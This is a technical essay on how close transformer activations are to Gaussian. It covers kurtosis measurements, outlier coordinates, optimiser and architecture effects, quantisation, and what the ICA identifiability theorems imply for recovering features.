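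Evidence suggests that transformers' activations change substantially during training. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, measured how unequal the typical sizes of the activation coordinates are, and found that standard transformers develop a few unusually large ones. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* tracks activations, weights and gradients throughout training in the open-source Pythia models, partly to link them to theories such as the neural tangent kernel. A change in coordinate sizes is hard to reconcile with hidden activations staying where they started, though it does not show that neurons have acquired meanings.

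### Residual connections and depth

Without residual connections, each layer's output would replace the existing vector instead of adding to it. Ji and colleagues analysed how this difference affects excess kurtosis over many layers, then trained transformers with and without residual connections.

In the residual-free case, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones after a nonlinearity. If the weights form a dense orthogonal matrix, the new excess kurtosis is about $1/d$ times the old. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, and a dense one spreads each row's weight over many coordinates. Both properties matter. The identity matrix, for example, is orthogonal but doesn't mix the coordinates.

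The nonlinearity creates new excess kurtosis at every layer. Ji and colleagues give values of about 2.4 for ReLU and 3.1 for GELU when the inputs are Gaussian. But an even mixture of 3,072 GELU outputs has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.001, so in theory the vector stays nearly Gaussian at any depth.

The argument assumes that the coordinates are independent, that training keeps the weight matrices close to orthogonal, and that attention stays spread out. If attention over 512 tokens instead puts all its weight on one of them, a given attention weight is 1 with probability 1/512 and 0 otherwise, so its excess kurtosis is about 507. A single mixing step would then have to remove much more excess kurtosis.

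By the rule of shares, a residual addition shrinks excess kurtosis by a constant factor. Ji and colleagues conclude instead that the addition preserves it, apart from a correction of order $1/d$. But by their figure for GELU, a layer adds 0.43 times the old coordinate's variance, so one addition roughly halves the excess kurtosis.

Each layer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input and adds roughly the same amount to it, so later additions matter less as the stream's variance grows. After 48 additions, two for each of 24 layers, the original coordinate supplies 1/21 of the variance, and an initial excess kurtosis of 100 would fall to about 0.2. Without residual connections, a single dense mixing step at width 768 would reduce the same initial value to 0.13. Residual connections therefore make mixing much slower, but with random weights the stream would still end up nearly Gaussian.

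The trained models show that something else happens. Ji and colleagues trained transformers with 24 layers, a width of 768 and 194 million parameters on about 13 billion tokens of web text. In their closest comparison, the two models had the same initial weight scheme, optimiser, learning rate and data, and differed only in whether they had residual connections. After 12,000 steps, the average excess kurtosis over all layers was 39.53 with residual connections and 0.02 without. After 50,000 steps it was 115.35 and 0.01. (With default initial weights and the more usual optimiser AdamW, the residual model reached 23,142.)

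Since random additions would have reduced the excess kurtosis, training must have created most of it. A plausible explanation is that some layers learn to write very large values to particular coordinates, and the residual connection carries these values forward. In a network without residual connections, the next layer would spread them over the whole vector. This explanation fits the contrast between the two models, but the idealised theory cannot explain the growth because it assumes random weights in the residual case.

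### How well the near-Gaussian model works

Ji and colleagues tested their models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The best residual model answered 45.2% correctly on average and the residual-free model 43.5%. Random guessing would score about 35%, so the residual-free model kept about five sixths of the residual model's advantage over guessing. All the models fell to about the guessing level when the researchers rounded their activations to four bits. The residual-free model was clearly worse on some tests, such as the easier of two sets of science questions (46.3% against 51.3%), and slightly better on two others. Ji and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so small differences may be noise. The residual-free accuracy also comes from a run with a lower learning rate than the one used in the matched comparison of kurtosis.

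Even so, the result is strong evidence that Gaussian mixing does not destroy information. A model whose coordinates have an excess kurtosis close to 0 throughout can predict text and answer questions nearly as well as one with heavy-tailed coordinates.

An orthogonal matrix rotates a vector, possibly with a reflection, and multiplying by its transpose reverses this exactly. A French feature that occupied one coordinate before the rotation would occupy some other direction afterwards, just as distinct from the other features. Each coordinate's histogram would look much more Gaussian, but no information would be lost.

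However, depth without residual connections makes learning difficult. The residual-free model only trained well with orthogonal initial weights, a special optimiser and attention scores scaled differently at each depth. With default initial weights, its loss stuck at about 7.4 within 1,000 steps, compared with 2.67 with all three. Guessing evenly among the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give 10.4. So the practical difficulty with repeated mixing seems to be getting gradient descent to find good weights, and a network that overcomes it can work with near-Gaussian coordinates.

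Ji and colleagues wanted to compress models and did not look for meaningful neurons or directions. Their result therefore shows that the network can use near-Gaussian coordinates, but not that an observer could find the features.

### How training can undo mixing

In some much smaller networks, a neuron starts as a Gaussian mixture and stops being one as it learns. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer, in which every neuron was connected to every pixel, on artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. To make an image, they drew a smoothly varying Gaussian pattern and passed each pixel through a function that flattens out at both ends. A strong version of this function pushes most pixels towards one of two values and gives the image sharp edges. The network had to distinguish two classes of images,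 one with a longer correlation length, meaning that pixels further apart tend to resemble each other.

A network with 100 hidden neurons got more than 98% of the answers right. About half of its neurons had developed localised receptive fields, with large weights on one small patch of the image and near-zero weights elsewhere. The others had wave-like weight patterns over the whole image.

Ingrosso and Goldt then made a control set of Gaussian images with the same covariances. The network did almost as well on these, but none of its neurons became localised, so localisation depended on the non-Gaussian part of the data. For Gaussian data the covariance contains all the information, and here it was the same at every position in the image. The principal components of such a covariance are waves that extend over the whole image, and the neurons learned combinations of those waves.

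To measure localisation, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio:

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

This is the earlier sum of fourth powers, adjusted for the length of the weight vector, and here it runs from 1/784 for equal weights to 1 for a single pixel. A neuron that becomes localised is therefore reducing the amount of mixing in its own input. (Neighbouring pixels in these images are correlated, so the formula holds only roughly.)

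In a network with eight neurons and 400 inputs arranged in a line, the weighted sums going into the neurons at first had an excess kurtosis close to 0, and a theory that treats them as Gaussian correctly predicted the network's error. Networks trained on the original data and on the Gaussian controls also had the same error at this stage, because both were learning only from the covariance. Later, at about the same time, the weights became localised, the excess kurtosis turned negative and the Gaussian theory no longer predicted the error correctly. In a simplified model with one neuron, removing the fourth-order cumulant from the learning equation prevented localisation. A neuron that starts with a near-Gaussian mixture of inputs can therefore still learn to be selective.

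Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out which kind of non-Gaussian data has this effect. For a single ReLU neuron early in training, they derived

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt} \approx \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top\Sigma_1\mathbf{w}}}\right) - (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,\mathbf{w}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the neuron's weights, $\tau$ sets the speed of learning, and $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances of the images with short and long correlations. The last term keeps the weights from growing without limit. The function $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately and determines the shape of the receptive field. If it rises faster than a straight line, a patch of weights that happens to start slightly larger than the rest grows faster and pulls ahead. If it rises more slowly, the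 differences even out. Which of these happens depends mainly on the distribution of the individual pixel values. Sufficiently negative excess kurtosis leads to localisation, and sufficiently positive excess kurtosis prevents it.

The derivation uses the central limit theorem. Lufkin and colleagues assume that, given the value of one pixel, the rest of the weighted sum is approximately Gaussian, which requires that no single term dominates. This is a good approximation for random initial weights, but it fails when the neuron becomes localised, because a few terms then dominate.

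Their experiments agreed with the theory. They trained a single neuron from 30 random starting points on data with varying excess kurtosis. The inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was negative and close to 0 when it was positive. In 26 of 28 runs on a dataset with pixel values of $+1$ and $-1$, the theory also predicted exactly where the receptive field would peak. With ten neurons the pattern was similar but less clean, and some neurons did not become localised even when the data favoured localisation.

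Lufkin and colleagues also showed that a heavy-tailed weighted sum is not evidence that a neuron has become selective, although the earlier work could be read as suggesting otherwise. Ingrosso and Goldt had observed that training made the weighted sums less Gaussian, and compared this to methods that deliberately search for non-Gaussian directions. But in heavy-tailed elliptical distributions, every weighted sum has the same shape whatever the weights are. In one such dataset, every possible neuron's weighted sum had infinite kurtosis, yet the trained neuron learned a wave over the whole image.

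It is unclear how far these results carry over to language models. Sparse features have strongly positive excess kurtosis, the condition that prevented localisation here. But the theory depends on images having the same statistics at every position, and the coordinates of a residual stream have no such symmetry. Although the neuron failed with positive excess kurtosis, Lufkin and colleagues recovered localised patches from data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66 using independent component analysis. This method looks for the least Gaussian directions and works whether excess kurtosis is positive or negative.

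## How close to Gaussian the activations of trained models are

Published values for the excess kurtosis of activations in trained transformers range from almost 0 to more than 20,000. Part of this range comes from real differences between models. The rest comes from researchers plotting different subsets of a model's activations and calling each one the distribution of activations.

### Three histograms

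If we run a model on a text and record the residual stream at one layer, we get a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. A pooled histogram uses every entry in the table, as the 2023 plots do. A single-token histogram uses one row, and a single-coordinate histogram uses one column. We can also make a histogram for any other direction by projecting every row onto it.

The pooled histogram shows the range of activation values, which matters to engineers who want to store each activation in a few bits. The single-token histogram can be used to test whether the coordinate axes differ from randomly chosen directions. The single-coordinate histogram is the relevant one for finding concepts, because it shows how the value of one coordinate varies with the text.

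The next table gives the excess kurtosis of all three in four invented cases, each with 1,024 coordinates. Apart from the change described, every entry is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Change | Pooled | Single token | Single coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the coordinates have twice the standard deviation | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Half of the tokens have vectors twice as long | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
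| One coordinate has a mean of 30 | 220 | 220 | 0 |
| One coordinate is 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 on average | 95 for that coordinate |

If each coordinate is Gaussian but half have twice the standard deviation of the rest, the narrower distributions concentrate in the middle of the pooled histogram, and nearly all the extreme values come from the wider ones. Values more than four standard deviations from the pooled mean are then about 12 times as common as in a Gaussian.

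The coordinate with a mean of 30 accounts for only 0.1% of the entries but almost all of the pooled kurtosis, even though its own histogram is an ordinary bell curve with an unusual mean. The coordinate that equals 10 on 1% of tokens is the only one in the table that might mark a concept, but it barely raises the pooled kurtosis.

The excess kurtosis of a single token's $d$ activations also cannot exceed about $d$, a limit it approaches when one activation is far larger in magnitude than the rest. Ji and colleagues obtained 23,142 for a residual model of width 768, so they must have computed this value over many tokens together, and it is not comparable with an average over single tokens.

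Kurtosis also measures only the size of outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) adds two measures of their structure: the fraction of layers in which the same coordinate is the top outlier, and the size of that coordinate on the first token relative to its size on all tokens.

### Fitting curves to pooled activations

Readers of the 2023 post soon disputed its description of the histograms. One reader fitted curves to the published plots and found that exponential decay fit some of them well, while a Gaussian did not. The two shapes can look alike near the centre but differ greatly in the tails. Between three and six standard deviations from the mean, the density falls by a factor of about 700,000 for a Gaussian, but only about 70 for a Laplace distribution, which decays exponentially on both sides.

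Another reader reported, from unpublished work, that activation tails usually lay between these two shapes, closer to the exponential one, but varied a lot between directions. He expected activations along random directions to be more Gaussian, whereas those along the directions of sparsity-trained neurons often had two peaks or a strong skew. This informal report is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which activations were much less Gaussian along a feature's own direction than along a random one.

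The follow-up post tested this more systematically by fitting a range of distributions to the residual-stream activations at each layer of three GPT-2 models and three Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters. In the Pythia models, the logistic distribution or one of its close relatives fitted best in 85% of cases. A logistic distribution resembles a Gaussian in the middle but has exponential tails and an excess kurtosis of 1.2. In the GPT-2 models, Student's t with few degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, fitted best in 37% of cases. With four or fewer degrees of freedom, this distribution has no finite kurtosis, so the measured kurtosis would tend to keep growing with more data.

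The author also found small secondary peaks on both sides of the main one. In the last layer of the smallest Pythia model, the distribution had two nearly symmetrical peaks. But the isolated spikes of outliers from the 2023 post did not appear, even in the same GPT-2 models.

This was a forum post by one person, and it used synthetic text: 200 sentences written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for each combination of ten subjects and twelve attributes, such as an angry tone or the Japanese language. The author fitted each combination separately, so each histogram covers a much narrower range of text than a model normally processes. The secondary peaks also depend on settings in the peak-finding software, which the author chose by hand, preferring to miss real peaks rather than report false ones. The secondary peaks were clearer for Japanese sentences in all the models, which suggests that at least some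 reflect the text and not just the architecture.

Even a perfect logistic fit would not show that individual coordinates have logistic distributions, because pooling Gaussians with suitably different variances can produce both logistic and Student's t distributions. If the coordinates are Gaussian and half of them have twice the standard deviation of the other half, the pooled excess kurtosis is already 1.1, close to the logistic value. The coordinates of trained transformers are known to differ in size. The objection to the word "Gaussian" in the 2023 post is therefore correct as a description of the plots, but it does not establish whether the pooled tails come from concepts or only from differences in variance between coordinates.

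### Individual coordinates across tokens

Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) looked at coordinates separately in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*. They trained a billion-parameter model with 24 layers and a width of 1,920 on 50 billion tokens, regularly measuring its activations on the same 500,000 tokens of web text. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its average absolute value was more than six times the average over all coordinates.

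An ordinary coordinate, number 600, had a roughly Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0. The outlier coordinates had means far from 0, and Nrusimha and colleagues concluded that they were shifted rather than stretched. This is the third case in the table above, where one displaced coordinate makes the pooled histogram extremely heavy-tailed without having heavy tails itself. A shift that is the same on every token carries no information about the text. (It can still affect the computation, much as a constant in an equation does.)

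Their plots cover one ordinary coordinate and two outliers, so they do not establish that all coordinates behave this way. But they suggest an explanation for the secondary peaks in the follow-up post. A coordinate with a moderately shifted mean would add a small bump to one side of a pooled histogram, though the post did not trace its peaks to particular coordinates.

Outlier coordinates appeared early in training, and their number rose quickly before falling to a stable level. Nrusimha and colleagues saw the same early growth in two public models, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that the largest values moved between coordinates from about step 400 to step 5,400, but had settled in a small, fixed set by step 15,000. The outliers were often largest in the deepest layers, particularly the last four.

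Some outliers also depend on the token. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outlier coordinates from "massive activations", which appear in certain layers and mostly on the first token or on delimiters such as punctuation. A coordinate with a massive activation would be heavy-tailed across tokens, and this could be simply because of a token's position in the text.

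### Rotating the residual stream

Fixed outlier coordinates in the residual stream are surprising, given the earlier rotation argument. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in their 2023 study of privileged bases, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. On a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once.

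Excess kurtosis, calculated over the coordinates of a single token's vector, is a measure that doesn't need an arbitrary threshold. If each feature has a random direction, a histogram of these coordinates should look Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0, because a standard way to draw a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same Gaussian and then rescale the vector. Averaged over many tokens, the measured value was far above 0. After a fixed random rotation of the same vectors, it was almost exactly 0.

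A random rotation gives any vector of $d$ coordinates an expected excess kurtosis of about $-6/(d+2)$, or $-0.005$ here, so the result after rotation was certain in advance. It confirms that the measure works, but it would be the same for a model with perfectly clear features as for a model with none. The high value before rotation is the informative finding.

Elhage and colleagues then tested what made the axes special. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before it enters a layer, was a possible cause because it treats coordinates separately. They replaced it with a version that has a single scale for the whole vector. The model performed equally well, and the tails of its activations, if anything, became heavier. Rounding errors could also have been the cause, since computers store numbers of different sizes with different precision. But rotating the trained model, along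 with all its weights, changed its loss by only a tiny amount from the baseline of 3.02.

They then trained two models with random rotations built in. In one, every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same rotation. Apart from rounding, this is the original network with its residual stream in different coordinates, so, as expected, it performed equally well. Its stream had an excess kurtosis of almost exactly 0, but the heavy tails reappeared when the researchers rotated the activations back into the basis in which the layers compute.

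In the other model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared a set of axes. It also performed essentially as well as the baseline, and its excess kurtosis was close to 0 in the stream and only slightly above 0 inside the layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that transformers do not need a privileged basis to work, which agrees with the residual-free model's results. The heavy tails seem to be a side effect of training that builds up when all the layers use the same axes.

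### Why zero does not mean that features are absent

Single-token excess kurtosis can be 0 even when no features are mixed. Suppose only one feature is active on a token, with strength $s$ and a random direction $\mathbf{d}$. The token's vector is then $s\mathbf{d}$. Its coordinates look like Gaussian draws because $\mathbf{d}$ is random, not because many features have been added together. Projecting the vector onto $\mathbf{d}$ gives back $s$ exactly.

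The feature could also be present on one token in a thousand, and its strength would then have very high kurtosis across tokens. A single-token histogram cannot show this because it contains no data from other tokens.

An excess kurtosis of 0 doesn't prove that the axes are meaningless. Elhage and colleagues point out that it would also occur if the features themselves had Gaussian strengths. If each coordinate held one such feature, and every feature was always active, each axis would have a meaning and the histogram would still be a bell curve. They consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse. With one sparse feature per coordinate and 82 of the 1,280 active on a typical token, the excess kurtosis would be about 44.

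A low value is therefore evidence against sparse features aligned with the coordinate axes, but it does not show that identifiable features are absent. A high value shows that the axes are unusual, though a researcher would still need to determine whether those coordinates represent anything.

### The role of the optimiser

After ruling out the other candidate causes, Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting a language model's weights during training. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so the update depends on which axes the weights use. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the axes just rotates the update. They did not directly compare models trained with Adam and SGD, and said that some other mechanism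 might be responsible.

Two researchers later ran this comparison on a small scale, training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with each optimiser. With Adam, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100. With SGD with momentum, which keeps the same symmetry as plain SGD, it stayed at about 0. SGD reached the same loss as Adam but needed roughly 16 times as many steps.

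Park and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters using a method meant to prevent outlier activations. Outliers interfere with quantisation, which stores numbers with less precision to save memory. If a single very large value sets the scale, most of the others round to zero. The models were trained with Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, without favouring individual coordinates. Muon decomposes the gradient matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the strengths of the different directions of change, and makes an update close to $UV^\top$, which gives all the directions equal strength.

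They combined Muon with a single-scale normalisation layer, much like the one in Elhage and colleagues' experiment. They also added a learned matrix next to the token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token), which can spread outliers over many coordinates. The table shows the results after training on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over ten benchmarks, first at 16-bit precision and then with weights, activations and stored attention values all rounded to four bits.

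| Training method | Excess kurtosis | 16-bit accuracy (%) | 4-bit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon for everything | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings, plus single-scale normalisation | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings, plus embedding matrix | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
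| Muon, with Adam for embeddings, plus both changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Replacing Adam for everything except the embeddings barely reduced the kurtosis, and using Muon throughout left it above 300. Only the combination of all three changes brought it to almost 0. Conversely, Elhage and colleagues had found that a single-scale normalisation layer did not help while Adam remained in use. The simplest reading is that the optimiser, the separate normalisation scales and the embeddings can each sustain outliers. That does not explain why switching to SGD was enough in the 12-million-parameter model, where the model size, data and replacement optimiser were different.

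The models with kurtosis of 1,818.56 and 0.04 had nearly the same accuracy at 16-bit precision. Park and colleagues then used their full method to train a model on a trillion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed low throughout. A capable model of this size therefore does not need extreme coordinates, although Park and colleagues did not test larger models. Their formula for kurtosis does not specify whether the values come from single tokens or a pool, so 0.04 alone cannot show that individual coordinates are Gaussian across a text.

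Rotation can remove the problem outliers cause for rounding, even in a model that already has them. When Park and colleagues rounded an Adam-trained model to four bits, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 14,475.51. Rotating the hidden activations of the MLPs and rounding the weights more carefully reduced it only to 3,723.46. Adding QuaRot reduced it to 16.62. QuaRot uses rotations to spread outliers over all the coordinates, which preserved information that rounding would otherwise have destroyed.

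Fine-tuning seems to have much less effect than the original training. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Adam and Muon for training small additions to an existing model's weights. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, and the differences were small.

### Differences between architectures

Adam does not always produce extreme outliers either. Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, kept a version of Adam but changed the architecture. Among other things, they moved the normalisation from before each attention or MLP part to after it, and normalised the vectors that attention compares. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the kurtosis of some activations was orders of magnitude lower than in a baseline with the design of Llama 3, at an equivalent loss. (They calculate kurtosis without subtracting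 the mean, so only the comparison between their own models is meaningful here.)

He and colleagues reduced outliers by combining an unnormalised architecture with an optimiser that does not scale each weight separately. Rounding the resulting model to eight bits raised its perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87. The same rounding raised the perplexity of a standard model trained with Adam from 16.00 to 63.4.

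The form of attention may also affect how close activations are to Gaussian. Ordinary attention uses softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For a token to get almost no weight, its score must be much lower than the others, which encourages extreme values. Dong and colleagues found that the largest score in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 4 to 10 during training. They report lighter tails overall in a 1.3-billion-parameter model that uses gated linear attention, which has no softmax. But the evidence is clearer for the models' weights than for their activations. The excess kurtosis of the weights levelled off above 2 in Qwen3 and near 1.1 in the other model, while activation kurtosis fluctuated in both. The model without softmax also still had heavy tails within small blocks of 16 by 16 values, and its gates could require inputs as extreme as $-120$.

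Ji and colleagues measured Qwen3-style models in which each layer learns how to weight earlier residual representations, and found that kurtosis rose in some places and fell in others. The activations of trained transformers vary in how Gaussian they are, and GPT-2's histograms are only one example.

### Inside the MLP

None of these results cover the activations of neurons. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) compared the vectors going into attention and the MLP with the values inside those parts, using web text and layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3-8B. The input vectors were approximately Gaussian, apart from some outliers. The values inside, including the activations of the MLP neurons, looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak, exponential tails and an excess kurtosis of 3.

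Liu and colleagues do not claim to know why. They mention that multiplying a random Gaussian vector by an independent random Gaussian matrix gives a generalised Laplace distribution, but weights and activations are not independent in a trained model. The design of the MLP probably also contributes. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity. Even without the nonlinearity, the product of two independent Gaussians with mean 0 has an excess kurtosis of 6. If the two sums were identical, the product would be a square, with an excess kurtosis of 12.

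Dong and colleagues found that the two sets of weights become more alike during training, which would make large values larger, and they regard this as a source of outliers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to explain the outliers, because they trained a model with a different activation function that also grows as the square of its input, and the model's kurtosis stayed low over 420 billion tokens.

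Nrusimha and colleagues found that some coordinates of the inputs to attention were consistently large, but that the hidden activations of the MLP mostly had no such coordinates. A few permanently large neurons are therefore not the main reason that neurons have heavier tails than coordinates of the residual stream.

We would expect this if neurons were usually quiet and occasionally responded strongly to something. However, Liu and colleagues' histograms pool neurons, and pooling perfectly Gaussian neurons could produce the same Laplace distribution if their variances were exponentially distributed. Only histograms of individual neurons could rule this out.

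The exact shape of the distribution near its centre, the most conspicuous part of the 2023 histograms, seems to matter little to the model. Liu and colleagues set the values closest to zero to exactly zero throughout the attention and MLP parts, including in the Gaussian-looking inputs. With 40% of the values removed, the perplexity of Llama-3-8B rose only from 5.87 to 6.21. The 40% of values closest to zero account for about 3.5% of the variance in a Gaussian distribution and 1.5% in a Laplace distribution.

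## What a Gaussian distribution hides and what it leaves visible

Near-Gaussian coordinates make a model's features hard to find only if Gaussian values hide those features. In one case they hide them completely, and an example with two features is enough to show this.

### Two features and a rotation

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents two independent features at right angles to each other. Their strengths, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher sees the activation vectors but does not know the feature directions. If both strengths are Gaussian, their joint density is

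$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$$

This density depends only on the distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of the activations is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by any angle leaves the distribution unchanged. More data would show the round shape more clearly but would never reveal the two directions.

Now suppose instead that each feature is active on only 5% of tokens, with a Gaussian strength. On about 90% of tokens neither feature is active, and the activation is at the origin. On 9.5% exactly one is active, and the activation lies along that feature's direction. Both are active on only 0.25%. The scatter plot is a cross whose arms point along the feature directions, and rotating the activations rotates the arms.

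A direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first feature gives the two features weights of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, so the formula for sums gives an excess kurtosis of

$$\kappa(\theta) = \kappa\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$$

This is 57 along the arms and 28.5 halfway between them for the sparse features, and 0 at every angle for the Gaussian features.

The round cloud and the cross have the same covariance, so a method that uses only variances and correlations can't find the arms. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variance, is such a method. If $\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{s}$, where the columns of $A$ are the feature directions and the strengths have variance 1, the covariance of the activations is $AA^\top$. Replacing $A$ with $AR$, for any rotation $R$, gives the same covariance. Specifying a rotation in $d$ dimensions takes $d(d-1)/2$ numbers,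 so with $d = 768$ the covariance leaves 294,528 numbers undetermined. If the data are jointly Gaussian, no other statistic can determine them, because the mean and covariance specify the whole distribution.

### When independent features can be recovered

Independent component analysis goes beyond the covariance by looking for directions along which the values are fully independent. Engineers in the 1980s were already separating mixed signals this way without a rigorous explanation of why it worked, according to *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018). Comon (1994) supplied that explanation in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*. His theorem applies when there are as many features as dimensions, the features are independent and the matrix $A$ is invertible. The distribution of $\mathbf{x}$ then determines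 $A$, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one feature is Gaussian. These ambiguities are harmless because the numbering of the features is arbitrary, and doubling a feature's strength while halving its vector leaves $\mathbf{x}$ unchanged.

Comon's proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem of 1953. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian.

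Rotating the sparse cross by 45 degrees shows why. A token with only feature 1 active, at strength 2, has coordinates $(1.41, 1.41)$, and a token with only feature 2 active at that strength has $(-1.41, 1.41)$. The coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because when one is large in magnitude, the other is nearly always equally large. If the features were Gaussian, uncorrelated coordinates would also be independent, and every rotation would pass the test.

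Comon's result follows from this. Suppose a matrix turns the activations into independent outputs. No non-Gaussian feature can contribute to two outputs, so each one has an output to itself. The single Gaussian feature that the theorem allows can't contribute to two outputs either, because those outputs would then be correlated. But two Gaussian features with equal variances can be replaced by their sum and difference, which are also independent.

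The directions of the non-Gaussian features remain unique even when several other features are Gaussian, as implied by a theorem that Wang and Seigal (2024) use in their proofs in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. With 700 sparse features and 68 Gaussian ones in 768 dimensions, a researcher could in principle recover all 700 sparse directions, leaving only the 68 Gaussian directions ambiguous among themselves.

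The condition for failure applies to the features before they are mixed, but a histogram of a coordinate shows values after mixing. In the earlier model with 16,384 features, each feature is very far from Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 597. After mixing, a typical coordinate is nearly Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0.11.

Pavan and Miranda contrast the central limit theorem with a theorem in the opposite direction. Cramér proved in 1936 that if a finite sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian, every variable in it is Gaussian. So a coordinate that includes even one sparse feature, independent of the others, cannot be exactly Gaussian. The two theorems are consistent because the central limit theorem describes a limit that a real network never reaches. The practical question is how much data it takes to tell the coordinate's distribution from a Gaussian.

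### More features than dimensions

Comon's theorem doesn't apply directly to superposition, where there are more features than dimensions, but Wang and Seigal extend it to this case. If no feature is Gaussian, the activations still determine the feature directions as long as no two are parallel. If one feature is Gaussian, almost every choice of directions in $d$ dimensions is identifiable when there are at most $d(d-1)/2$ features, but almost none is when there are more than $d(d-1)/2 + 1$. With 768 dimensions the limit is 294,528 features, far more than the 16,384 in the example.

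The extra information comes from the fourth cumulant, which along a unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ equals

$$\sum_i c_i\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)^4$$

where $c_i$ is the fourth cumulant of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction. Each choice of $\mathbf{u}$ gives another equation for the unknown directions. Below the same limit, these equations almost always have a unique solution, provided that every non-Gaussian feature has a nonzero $c_i$. A Gaussian feature has $c_i = 0$ and drops out, so its direction has to come from the covariance.

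In one of Wang and Seigal's examples above the limit, three features share two dimensions. The Gaussian feature could have the direction $(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$ without changing the data. The directions of the other two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are the same in both versions.

However, knowing the directions is not enough to recover the strengths. With more features than dimensions, no matrix can turn every activation vector back into the strengths that produced it. In the example of the five features spaced evenly round a circle, if the two neighbours of feature 1 are both on at strength 1, they add up to the same vector as feature 1 on its own at strength 0.62. If features are sparse, the explanation with fewer active features is usually right, but not always.

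*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this ambiguity for a statistical model in which each activation is a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a learned dictionary. The paper proves that one way of training it recovers all the feature directions when the data come from the statistical model. The proof does not establish that language models produce such data.

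Independence is also a strong assumption. If two features always occurred together in the same proportion, their vectors would always appear as one sum, and we could not tell from activations alone that there were two.

### Why most projections look Gaussian

Near-Gaussian histograms can also arise without any summing of independent features. In *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions, mainly that most data vectors have about the same length and most pairs are nearly perpendicular. Their theorem describes a limit, and *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for a fixed number of data points and dimensions.

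Suppose a model had a vocabulary of 1,024 equally common words and represented each with a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. The data would be 1,024 separate points, which is far from a Gaussian cloud. If we project these points onto a random direction, each word's value is its vector's overlap with that direction. These overlaps are like independent draws from a Gaussian, so their histogram is a bell curve. Along the vector for a single word, though, the value is 1 for that word and 0 for all the others, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 1,019.

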